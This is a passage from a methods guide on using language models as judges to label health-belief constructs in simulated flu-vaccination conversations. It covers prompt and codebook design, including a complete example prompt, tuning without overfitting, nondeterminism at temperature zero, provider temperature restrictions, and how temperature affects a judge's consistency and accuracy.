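That could be spill-over, or the two behaviours could occur together, since an assistant that agrees to be someone's therapist may well promise to be there every day. Separate calls would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Kim and colleagues did not run them. A researcher can easily check by labelling a sample of replies twice, once jointly and once separately, or by reversing the order of the constructs. If the labels change, the joint call is affecting them.

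When one call contains many texts, the judge also has to keep its answers aligned with the rows. Camporese and colleagues asked for a complete spreadsheet and had to exclude several models, some of which returned too many or too few rows. If one row is missing, every later label may be attached to the wrong text. Numbering the texts and requiring the judge to include the number in each answer makes this error easier to detect.

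### Context and the option of no label

The meaning of a short answer such as "Very" can depend on the doctor's question, which may have been about how likely the patient is to catch flu or how bad it would be. But a judge that sees the question may label the doctor's words instead of the patient's. If the doctor asks "Are you afraid of ending up in hospital?" and the patient says "Let me think about it until next week", only the doctor's question expresses severity.

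Researchers usually provide context and mark the target. The HALC manifesto prompt gives the preceding and following text and marks the sentence in between as the target. Xiao and colleagues labelled whole conversations at once and, when they had to divide a long one, included the preceding turns. Kim and colleagues gave their judge the user's turn together with the reply. None of them ran the same judge with and without context, so it is unknown how many labels the context changes. The effect is probably largest for short replies.

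The prompt should also let the judge answer that no construct applies. The question "Which of these four beliefs does the reply express?" seems to require a choice even when a patient says only "Let me think about it", and whichever belief the judge picks will count towards coverage. Asking for a separate yes/no answer for each construct avoids this, because the judge can answer no to all four. In the humanitarian benchmark, the models could choose "Other" for needs outside the list and "Unrelated response" for interviews that expressed no need. On the 40 interviews that tested "Other", none of the 14 selected models got more than 91% right, the team's threshold for a strength. The team warns that models tend to assign the nearest available category instead. Offering the option may therefore not be enough, so the prompt should also tell the judge not to pick a construct just because it is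 the closest.

### Quotations and reasons

Xiao and colleagues required the judge to justify each code by quoting the phrase that triggered it. A program can then search the text for each quotation and flag any that the model invented. A human checker can also quickly see what the judge relied on. But a genuine quotation can be poor evidence. For the neighbour remark, the judge would quote "My neighbour had it last year", which is accurate but doesn't settle whether the remark expresses the construct. Xiao and colleagues did not measure whether requiring quotations changed the labels. The requirement may discourage labels with no basis in the text, or it may prompt the judge to search for something quotable.

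Whether the judge should also give reasons depends partly on when it gives them. A reason written before the label can influence the model's choice of label, whereas one written afterwards can't and may simply be a plausible justification for it. The HALC prompts placed the reason first, so their comparison is between giving a reason before the label and giving no reason.

In Reich and colleagues' regression over all the prompts, asking for a justification lowered alpha by 0.03 to 0.04. Yet 40 of the 41 acceptable prompts asked for one, and about 4% of the prompts that did so were acceptable, against 0.2% of those that did not. The regression averages over many poor prompts, and asking for reasons may lower alpha when the model has little guidance but raise it when the prompt also gives a list of indicators and steps. Reich and colleagues favour a similar explanation and included a detailed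 justification in their recommended design. However, they tested that design on the same 100 comments, and they acknowledge that their analysis of how techniques interact is exploratory.

Specific steps worked better than a general request to reason. Alpha rose by 0.04 when the prompt told the model to read the category description, consider the comment in light of it, and then answer. "Think step by step" had no detectable effect, and neither did assigning the model a role.

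Many current models can reason before they answer, and the humanitarian benchmark compared the same models with this setting on and off. With reasoning on, alpha rose from 0.65 to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.73 to 0.87 for Gemma 4 31B. It rose only from 0.82 to 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.6, which already did well without reasoning. The research team says that reasoning consistently added 10 to 15 points to its accuracy score, which gives partial credit for secondary needs, but its figures show a gain of only about two points for Opus. These effects are much larger than any from a written justification in the HALC tests. However, the task was to decide which of several needs mattered most, which probably benefits more from deliberation than a yes/no question about one short reply does.

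### Answers that a program cannot read

Researchers usually ask the model for JSON, a text format in which each value has a name, such as "severity": 0, so that they can fill the label matrix automatically. Models sometimes leave out a bracket or return two answers where the prompt asked for one. Reich and colleagues repaired the answers they could and resent failed requests until they got a valid answer or reached a limit. An average of 0.89 of the 100 comments still had no usable label with one request per comment, compared with 0.15 with five requests, because a comment needed only one valid answer to get a label. In the humanitarian benchmark, the selected models gave invalid answers in 0% to 2.1% of cases.

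Resending a request after a formatting error works best when the output is random. At a temperature of zero, the model will often make the same error, and the researcher may have to change the prompt or raise the temperature for that one text. Either change means a few labels come from a slightly different judge, which is worth reporting. If no attempt succeeds, the label should stay blank. Some services can restrict the model to tokens that keep the JSON valid, which prevents formatting errors but not wrong labels.

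Format requirements also affect which models researchers can compare. Camporese and colleagues dropped Kimi K2 Thinking because it returned malformed files or the wrong number of entries, so we don't know how well it would have labelled the comments. Claude first produced a broken web application instead of a spreadsheet, but gave the right number of answers when the researchers asked for a structured list.

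### A complete prompt for the flu conversation

The following prompt labels one reply for all four constructs, so the conversation takes six calls. A program replaces the words in curly brackets at the end.

```
Label one reply by a patient in a conversation about flu
vaccination. Decide separately for each of the four constructs
below whether the reply expresses it.

SUSCEPTIBILITY: the patient's belief about their own chance of
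catching flu.
Include: any view on how likely this is, high or low.
Exclude: how bad flu would be (severity); other people's
illnesses, unless the patient relates them to their own chance.
Counts: "I catch everything that goes round the office."
Does not count: "Half my office was off with flu."

SEVERITY: the patient's belief about how serious flu would be.
Include: any view on flu's effects, serious or mild.
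Exclude: unpleasant effects of the vaccine (barriers).
Counts: "At my age it could put me in hospital."
Does not count: "My arm was sore for a week after the jab."

The BENEFITS label covers advantages the patient sees in being vaccinated, including protection for the patient or for other people. It excludes a wish to stay healthy with no link to the vaccine. For example, "Then I couldn't pass it on to my wife" counts, but "I try to eat well in winter" does not.

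BARRIERS: anything the patient sees as an obstacle to vaccination.
Include: side effects, cost, fear, lack of time or access.
Exclude: hesitation the patient gives no reason for.
Counts: "The clinic is an hour away by bus."
Does not count: "I haven't decided yet."

A reply may express several constructs or none. A construct that does not fit gets the label 0, even if it is the closest of the four.

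Use the doctor's question only to work out what the reply means.
Do not label anything that only the doctor says.

For each construct, first copy the exact words of the reply that
express it, or leave the quote empty. Then give a reason in one
sentence, applying the rules above. Then give the label, 1 or 0.

Return only JSON in this form:
{"susceptibility": {"quote": "", "reason": "", "label": 0},
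 "severity":       {"quote": "", "reason": "", "label": 0},
 "benefits":       {"quote": "", "reason": "", "label": 0},
 "barriers":       {"quote": "", "reason": "", "label": 0}}

Doctor's question: {question}
Patient's reply: {reply}
```

The opening lines state the unit and the task. They don't assign the model a role because roles had no detectable effect in the HALC tests. The word "separately" is there so that the model makes four decisions instead of picking one of four options.

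Each codebook entry starts with a definition that states whose belief it is and what the belief is about. The "Include" line covers cases that a reader might overlook, such as a patient who thinks they never catch flu, which is a belief about low susceptibility. The "Exclude" line names the neighbouring construct, where there is one, so that the judge knows where an excluded remark belongs. The example that does not count is similar enough to one that would count to show where the boundary lies. All eight examples are invented, and none repeats any of the six replies the judge has to label.

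The next two lines let the judge return an empty result and forbid falling back on the nearest match. The two after that let the judge use the doctor's question to interpret "it" or "very", but not as evidence.

The JSON template repeats the order set by the instruction on quotations and reasons, because a model that fills in the template from left to right will write the label wherever the template puts it. The phrase "applying the rules above" is meant to make the model refer to the codebook in its reason. The template names all four constructs, so a program can detect a missing one. Every label in the template is 0, which might bias the model towards 0. A researcher could test this by replacing the zeros with a description such as "1 or 0".

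The question and reply come last, so the long first part stays identical in every call. Some services charge less for text they have recently processed, so six calls can cost less than the full per-token price.

Under this prompt, the neighbour remark should get a 0 for susceptibility, which lowers the patient's coverage from 3/4 to 2/4. No general technique can determine whether to exclude other people's illnesses, so the researcher has to decide based on the theory, preferably before seeing which rule gives the better score.

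### Revising the codebook where models disagree

Few researchers can foresee every such case. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between models to find them. They had six models from different companies apply an early codebook of 29 tutoring moves, plus a "none" label, to 6,595 things that tutors had said to students. For each utterance they computed

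D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where n is the number of models, p is the share of models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. For a yes/no cell in the flu matrix the scale is shorter. If six judges split three to three on the neighbour remark, the sum is 1 and D is 1/log₂ 6 ≈ 0.39, the highest value possible. The ranking of the cells therefore matters more than the number.

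Two experts then gave three kinds of input on the disputed material, and a model used that input to revise the codebook. He and colleagues tested each version on 4,032 utterances that the experts had labelled earlier and that the revising model never received.

| Source of the codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Early codebook, unrevised | – | 53.4% |
| Model revises it alone | – | 53.1% |
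| Experts check and edit the model's revisions | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answer the model's questions about the rules | 179 minutes | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label disputed utterances and explain why | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts revise it themselves over six months | about 300 hours, including labelling | 57.8% |

Labels with more disagreement were harder to assign correctly. With the early codebook, F1 was only 0.30 on the ten labels with the most disagreement and 0.66 on the ten with the least. F1 combines missed and wrongly assigned labels into one score, which is 1 when there are neither. After the experts explained their decisions on 120 disputed utterances, F1 on the ten high-disagreement labels rose to 0.57.

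The table overstates what three hours of expert time can achieve. The experts had already spent six months on the project and knew its difficult cases. The same two people had also written the test labels, so their explanations could have passed on their own labelling habits. They also completed the three tasks in the same order, with the most successful one last. The comparison between the kinds of input is more informative. Asking experts to approve a model's proposals achieved almost nothing, while asking them to decide concrete cases and explain why helped a good deal. In the flu example, a psychologist would label the neighbour remark and a few dozen others like it, with reasons, before anyone edited the susceptibility entry.

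Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. If six judges all mislabel the neighbour remark as susceptibility, D is 0 and no expert will look at it. Adding a random sample of the unanimous cells to the experts' list would catch some of these mistakes.

### Tuning and testing on the same labels

If a researcher keeps the prompt revisions that raise agreement with the gold labels and then reports agreement with those same labels, the figure will be too high, because part of the gain comes from fitting chance features of the sample. Suppose that 100 prompts each have a true accuracy of 85%. On a sample of 100 comments, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.6 points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 94% by chance. In practice, prompts for the same model share many of their errors, so the inflation is smaller, but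 the best prompt's measured accuracy is still likely to be too high.

The HALC project includes both good and bad practice here. Reich and colleagues warn against overfitting, advise keeping revisions to a minimum and call for new gold labels if many revisions are needed. For the manifestos, they revised each prompt twice on a sample and then applied it to the whole collection. When the Qwen model judged whether a sentence concerns migration, alpha was 0.73 on the sample of 1,686 sentences and 0.74 on all 115,182. When it judged whether the sentence is about immigration or integration, alpha went from 0.69 to 0.67. Two rounds of revision guided by the codebook therefore inflated the scores little or not at all. For company reports, however, they revised the prompt once and scored it on the same 2,902 paragraphs, so the alphas of 0.51 for Qwen and 0.69 for Gemma have no independent check.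 The best prompts from the first experiment were also scored on the same 100 comments used to select them.

A researcher with 40 labelled flu conversations could use 20 to revise the prompt and leave the other 20 untouched until the wording is final. Xiao and colleagues likewise froze their codebook before the full run. All replies from one conversation should go in the same set, because replies from one simulated patient resemble each other. Any example in the prompt must come from the first 20 or from outside both sets. If the researcher changes the prompt again after a disappointing result on the second 20, those conversations become part of the tuning set, and the next test needs new ones.

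## Whether a temperature of zero gives the same labels every time

With the same prompt and a temperature of zero, most cells in the label matrix will stay the same from run to run, but close calls can still change. Researchers can no longer set the temperature on many recent models.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the same prompt often gives different text at a temperature of zero, even though the model's weights don't change between calls and the software always takes the token with the largest logit (greedy decoding). The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as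 "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

### Rounding and batches

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Calculating a logit involves many long sums, so a different order of addition can change it slightly.

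Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model generates text, the graphics processor (GPU) almost never adds numbers in the order its parallel cores finish. Adding them in that order could change the total each time, which is how many engineers explain labels that vary at temperature zero. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

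The company traces most of the variation to the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work differently depending on the batch size. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself, but with a small one some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split a sum across several cores and then add the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. The judge's logits for a patient's reply therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment, though not on the content of their requests. The server would produce the same output if it received the same set of requests again, but a researcher can't control what other users send.

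LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* identifies the reuse of earlier computations as a second cause of variation in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. A kernel may add up the stored part of a prompt and the new part separately, so the order of addition differs from that of a prompt processed all at once. The flu prompt begins with the same codebook in every call to save money, so its rounding may differ slightly between the first call and later ones.

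### When rounding changes a label

These differences are tiny, so they change a label only when the two options are almost tied. For the neighbour remark, the logit of "yes" was 1 higher than that of "no". A small rounding error would not reverse that order, but it might if the difference were only 0.001. In that case, the probability of "yes" at temperature 1 would be 50.02%, and the label at temperature zero could depend on how busy the server was.

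*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that judges asked to pick the safer of two answers sometimes changed their choice at temperature zero. It attributes these changes to noise in the computation, which can alter the verdict only if the model gives the two options similar logits. If this is right, a changed verdict isn't necessarily a fault, because the judge may rate the two answers as about equally safe. The paper recommends running judges whose choices change several times and averaging the results.

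A judge that writes out its reasons first has more chances to produce different labels across runs, because a near-tie between two words at any point can change the text that follows. One run might begin with "The patient mentions a neighbour's flu" and another with "The remark concerns someone else", and the label may depend on that opening. The label in the neighbour cell could therefore change at temperature zero, even though a judge answering immediately would give a clear "yes".

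### Kernels that always add in the same order

Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding the numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together. For most of the arithmetic, they divide up the work the same way every time, even when another way would be faster. The hardest part to make batch-invariant is attention, the step in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 on one occasion and into a different number of pieces on another, depending on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size at 256, so it always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

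With these kernels, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman, but the kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. LMSYS then built the kernels into SGLang and tested three versions of the attention kernel. Two of them had an average slowdown of about 34%, and the slowdowns in individual tests of all three ranged from 24% to 55%. LMSYS also ran checks of 50 trials each, in which the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt and the deterministic mode always produced only one.

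That slowdown hardly matters for a few thousand short replies. Only whoever operates the server can install the kernels, so they are more useful to researchers who run a model themselves than to those who pay for access to one. Even with the kernels, if "yes" leads "no" by only 0.001, the judge will return "yes" every time on one machine but may return "no" every time on a different type of GPU or with another version of the software.

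### How often verdicts change at temperature zero

Yagubyan measured how often two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, changed their verdicts as judges. Each model compared two answers to each of 29 questions from ten categories, such as writing, coding and ethics, and picked the better one or declared a tie. It judged each question 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature zero. Yagubyan calculated each question's flip rate and averaged the rates.

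| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate, temperature 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Questions with the same verdict all 50 times | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate, temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero removed 79% of the flips for one judge and 43% for the other. At temperature 1, the median flip rates were low, so most of the instability came from a minority of questions. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent labels on seven of the 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them.

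Yagubyan thinks the remaining flips probably come from rounding and batching in the service's computation. The order of the answers could be another cause. Yagubyan shuffled which answer came first between repeats in the main run, and apparently did the same at temperature zero. A judge that leans towards the first answer will change its verdict when the order changes, even if its arithmetic is repeatable. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%, the same as the worst question. The figures for temperature zero may therefore overstate how often identical calls disagree.

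Using fewer repeats at temperature zero slightly lowers the measured flip rate. If a judge is evenly split between two verdicts, the measured rate averages about 44% over 50 repeats but only 38% over ten, because a small sample is more likely to be lopsided by chance. This effect is much too small to explain the drop from 13.3% to 2.8%.

Changing the prompt also changed verdicts. Yagubyan compared two templates with the same meaning on ten questions, running each template 20 times per question on each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (25%), two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. The templates differed in more than wording, because the second told the judge to think step by step while the first asked only for a label. Some majorities would also have changed if Yagubyan had run the first template again, since 20 repeats don't reliably identify the majority when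 the judge is almost evenly split. Without that rerun for comparison, 25% is best read as an upper estimate of the effect of wording.

Yagubyan then asked how many runs it takes for a majority vote to match the verdict of all 50.

| Questions | Runs for 90% agreement | Runs for 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable ones (flip rate below 10%) | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable ones | 15 | more than 50 |

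A single run matched the majority verdict 86.6% of the time. The neighbour remark has a 73% chance of a "yes", so it would also need 11 runs for a 95% chance that the majority is "yes". Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from the majority incorrect, but the experiment had no right answers to compare them with. All these numbers also come from temperature 1, so researchers can't use them to work out how many runs they need at zero, where Yagubyan recommends at least ten.

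### From preferences to construct labels

Choosing between two good answers is a different task from deciding whether a reply expresses a belief. Yagubyan, who calls the experiment a stress test, deliberately picked answers of similar quality, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Most cells in the flu matrix are much easier to judge, so flip rates should be lower for construct labels overall, though perhaps not for remarks like the one about the neighbour.

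A smaller experiment in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) is closer to construct labelling, because the judge scored one response at a time. It scored each of 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. Temperature zero removed nearly all of the variation between repeated scores, but not all of it. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. If the judge gave only whole-number scores, 0.07 would be consistent with about five of the 30 responses each having one score that differed by one from the other four.

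Ratings of how clearly a reply expresses a construct will probably vary somewhat between repeats, as yes-or-no labels do. Yagubyan's judges also scored every answer from 1 to 10, 50 times each at temperature 1, and about 45% of the variance in those scores came from differences between repeats. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Nearly all the answers were good, so they differed little in quality, and the 45% would probably be lower for more varied texts.

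An unstable cell affects a coverage score only if it decides whether a construct counts as present. Suppose each of 100 simulated conversations has one such cell, with a flip rate of 8%, about the average for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero. A flip changes that conversation's coverage by 25 percentage points. If the flips are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average coverage over all 100 conversations will typically vary by less than one point between runs. A researcher comparing two generators on hundreds of conversations can therefore mostly ignore the flips, but they matter to a researcher who discards every conversation with coverage below 3/4, because some conversations will pass or fail by chance.

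### A safety test that ran at the default temperature

A researcher may also believe that a judge runs at temperature zero when it doesn't. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that tests AI systems for safety. The program sends a system's answers to a judge, which marks each one as pass or fail. It never set a temperature, so the provider silently used its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline answers passed only about half the time.

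Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation in labels but did not eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers under several sampling settings, including one that allows only the most probable token at each step. That setting removes randomness from sampling, so any remaining variation must come from the logits or from a service that doesn't apply the setting. The labels for one or two of the seven borderline items still changed between runs.

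These pass/fail verdicts resemble construct labels more closely than Yagubyan's preferences do, because the judge assesses one answer against a criterion. But Tamba looked at items that were already borderline, so the result isn't a flip rate for labels in general. It supports the narrower conclusion that the cases that vary at temperature 1 are the ones to check for variation at zero, which fits the explanation from rounding. Tamba recommends that evaluation programs report how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same item, alongside the scores.

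### Models that no longer accept a temperature

For many models released in 2026, researchers can no longer assume that they can even request a temperature of zero.

| Model | What happens to a requested temperature of 0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The request fails with an error |
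| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 (through OpenRouter) | Ignored |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | Supported |
| Open-weight models on the researcher's own hardware | Supported |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature from their requests unless reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they never accept a temperature. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many providers, confirms that OpenAI rejects GPT-6 Astra requests that include one.

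The same OpenAI rule covers token probabilities. With a judge that answers immediately, the researcher could see from a single call that "yes" has a 73% probability for the neighbour remark, and mark the cell as uncertain. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI doesn't provide token probabilities, so the researcher has to estimate the split between "yes" and "no" from repeated runs.

Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to LiteLLM. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the model's reasoning can't be switched off either, and Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says the same of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, drops the temperature setting without returning an error for the older Claude Opus 4.7 and, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration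 Guide*, for Claude Sonnet 5.

In late 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* later stated that this model ignores any other value, and Google tells developers to delete the setting from requests to both this model and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Future generations will return an error instead of ignoring the setting, according to Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer who summarised Google's migration guide. Google Cloud also says that reasoning cannot be turned off on some Google models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

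An ignored setting is worse for a researcher than an error, because an error stops the program. A script that requests a temperature of zero from Gemini 3.6 Flash runs normally and returns labels, so the researcher may report a temperature of zero for labels that the model sampled at random. Schmalbach similarly notes that a successful request doesn't show that the setting took effect. A researcher can easily check by sending one borderline reply 20 times at temperature zero and 20 times at temperature 1. If the labels vary about as much both times, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

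Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends the thinking level (Google's version of reasoning effort) or a fixed JSON structure as other ways to make output more predictable. A fixed structure controls only the format, so the label could still switch between 0 and 1. More reasoning might lead the judge to the same conclusion more often, or it might create more chances to reach a different one. Google offers no measurements for tasks like this one.

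A researcher who insists on temperature zero therefore has to use an older model, an open-weight one, or a newer one with reasoning switched off. Each choice may reduce accuracy. Reasoning greatly improved some models' labels in the humanitarian benchmark, and it would make little sense to give up a gain that large to keep a few borderline labels from changing.

### What a researcher can still fix

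The researcher can still choose an exact model version. Companies update their models, so a general name such as "gpt-4.1-mini" may later point to a different version from the one that produced the labels. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* also lists dated names, such as "gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14", which each refer to one version. Some models have no dated name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only "gpt-6-astra" as the default version, so a researcher using that model should at least record the dates of the runs.

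Dated versions are also temporary. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5, including the version dated August 2025, on December 11, 2026. GPT-5 was one of the judges in the study of security comments, so after that date nobody will be able to repeat its labels through OpenAI, even if the researchers recorded their settings.

Reasoning effort is worth setting explicitly, because the default can change between models. It was "high" for Claude Opus 5 but is "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5, so a researcher who switches from one to the other without setting it also lowers the effort. Anthropic notes that Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 even at the same level. Gemini 3.8 Flash also defaults to "medium", according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, but there is no reason to assume that Google's "medium" matches Anthropic's.

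Services between the researcher and the model can also interfere with a model's settings. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. Anyone who compared low and high effort on those models through OpenRouter before that date may have tested the same setting twice. A methods section should therefore name the service as well as the model.

Some services accept a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. With the same seed and the same logits, the software picks the same tokens even at temperature 1. But a seed doesn't stop rounding from changing the logits. OpenAI never guaranteed identical results with its seed setting, which it has now deprecated. OpenAI's API responses can also include a "system fingerprint", which helps researchers notice when the company has changed something on its side.

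Only researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can hold constant everything that affects its labels. They can keep the weights file, use the same GPU type and software version every time, and switch on batch-invariant kernels. With a fixed seed, SGLang's deterministic mode lets a researcher sample ten varied answers at temperature 1 and later reproduce them exactly. When LMSYS introduced this mode, it supported only models that use all their weights for every token, and guaranteed identical results only on one or two GPUs. Larger open models often meet neither condition, so a researcher should check that the current version supports a model before choosing it as a judge.

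Simulated conversations can also vary between runs at temperature zero. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, changed whether it complied with harmful requests. The flip rate was 23.6% at temperature 1 and 5.1% at zero. A researcher who regenerates the flu patient at temperature zero may get different replies, so a change in coverage could come from the patient or from the judge. Saving the conversation before labelling it avoids this. Saving the judge's complete output, including quotations and reasons, lets others check the reported score even after the model is no longer available.

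## Whether temperature affects correctness and whether repeated runs help

Most researchers set the temperature between 0 and 1. Within that range, temperature strongly affects how often a judge repeats its label but has little effect on how often the label is right. Taking a majority vote over several runs corrects some labels and makes others wrong. It is mainly useful for showing which labels the judge was close to reversing.

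### Two ways temperature can change a label

If the judge answers immediately, temperature changes the probability of each label but not how the labels rank. For the neighbour remark, the chance of a "yes" falls from 73% at temperature 1 to 62% at 2 and 58% at 3, but "yes" remains more likely than "no" however high the temperature. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* that temperature should mainly affect how much verdicts vary and should not change average accuracy much.

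Suppose a judge labels 100 close calls like the neighbour remark, and its more probable label is correct in 60 of them. At temperature zero it gets 60 right. At temperature 1 it has a 73% chance of being right on each of those 60 and a 27% chance on each of the other 40, so it gets about 55 right. Two runs at temperature 1 would give the same label in only about 61 of the 100 cases. Consistency drops by 39 points but accuracy by only five, because random draws also correct some labels that would be wrong at temperature zero.

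A judge that gives its reasons first is different, because temperature also affects the text that leads to the label. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge's reason for the neighbour remark starts in one of two ways:

- "The patient mentions a neighbour's flu" (55% of runs), after which the judge labels the remark "yes" 60% of the time.
- "The remark concerns someone else" (45% of runs), after which it labels the remark "yes" 10% of the time.

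The overall probability of "yes" is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 37.5%, so a vote over many runs would be "no". At temperature zero, the judge always takes the first opening and then the more probable label after it, which is "yes". The vote matches the codebook here. With other numbers, the label at temperature zero would be the right one, so we can't tell from theory alone which setting is more accurate.

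### A test at six temperatures

Li and colleagues measured the effect of temperature at 0.01, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. Their judges compared pairs of answers to 500 questions in three ways: picking the better answer, scoring each answer from 1 to 10, or picking the better answer with a reference answer provided. Each prompt had two versions, one asking only for a verdict or score and one asking for a brief explanation first. For 350 questions, the correct verdict was a human preference from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers. The other 150 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, and GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts after seeing the correct answers. The team ran every combination ten times, which took 180,000 calls for each of the two main judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B.

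The table gives simple averages of the results for these two judges. Consistency is the share of consecutive repeats that gave the same verdict.

| | Temperature 0.01 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only: agreement with the reference | 60% | 59% | 57% |
| Verdict only: consistency | 97% | 91% | 78% |
| Verdict only: unusable answers | 0% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Explanation first: agreement with the reference | 58% | 57% | 52% |
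| Explanation first: consistency | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Explanation first: unusable answers | 5% | 6% | 21% |

Consistency falls much faster than agreement, as expected from the made-up case. At temperature 1, explanations made verdicts less repeatable in all twelve comparisons, which fits the idea that an explanation that opens differently can lead to a different label.

Li and colleagues also estimated the effect of temperature separately for each judge, prompt and type of judgement, by comparing runs at 1.5 or above with runs below 1.5. The higher temperatures lowered agreement by 0.01 to 0.03 and consistency by 0.10 to 0.17, and raised the share of unusable answers by 0.01 to 0.09. With the verdict-only prompt, the change in agreement was too small to distinguish from zero.

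That comparison puts 0.01 and 1.0 in the same group, so it doesn't help a researcher choose between them, but the detailed results do. When the temperature increased from 0.01 to 1.0, agreement fell in 12 of 24 combinations of judge, prompt, task and question set, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 2. The average loss was about one percentage point, and the largest was six points, when Qwen scored MMLU-Pro answers without giving an explanation.

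Some of the loss at higher temperatures comes from broken formatting, which Li and colleagues consider an important cause. Gemma with the verdict-only prompt is a cleaner test of temperature itself, because it returned almost no unusable answers at the three temperatures in the table. Between 0.01 and 3.0, its agreement fell by only 1 to 3 points, while its consistency fell by 7 to 32.

Li and colleagues also limited each draw to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A verdict with a probability of 97% could therefore never change, so their judges were probably somewhat more consistent than they would have been without the limit.

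### Whether harder judgements need a higher temperature

Despite these results, Li and colleagues conclude that high temperatures become "essential when deeper decision-making and reasoning are required". Their figures don't support this. The fairest test is the harder question set with the prompt that asks for an explanation. Agreement there, averaged over both judges and all three types of judgement, was 61% at a temperature of 0.01, 60% at 1.0 and 52% at 3.0. None of the six combinations of judge and judgement type had higher agreement at 3.0 than at 0.01.

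The advice rests on examples in which the judge wrote fuller explanations at high temperatures. In one, two assistants calculated the probability that two dice add up to at least 3, which is 35/36. The first answered 1/3 and the second answered 1. The judge preferred the second assistant in all the printed explanations, at temperatures of 0.01, 2.0 and 3.0, so the extra reasoning did not change its preference. At 3.0 it also wrongly said that the second assistant had reached 35/36. In another example, about scoring reviews, the judge misreported several of the assistants' scores at 3.0 but reported them correctly at lower temperatures. Mistakes like these would be serious in construct labelling, where the judge has to work from what the patient said.

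Li and colleagues also suggest taking a majority vote over several high-temperature runs and having a second model at low temperature correct the first one's output. Either might work, but they report results for neither, even though they could have calculated the vote from their ten repeats.

### Average scores barely move

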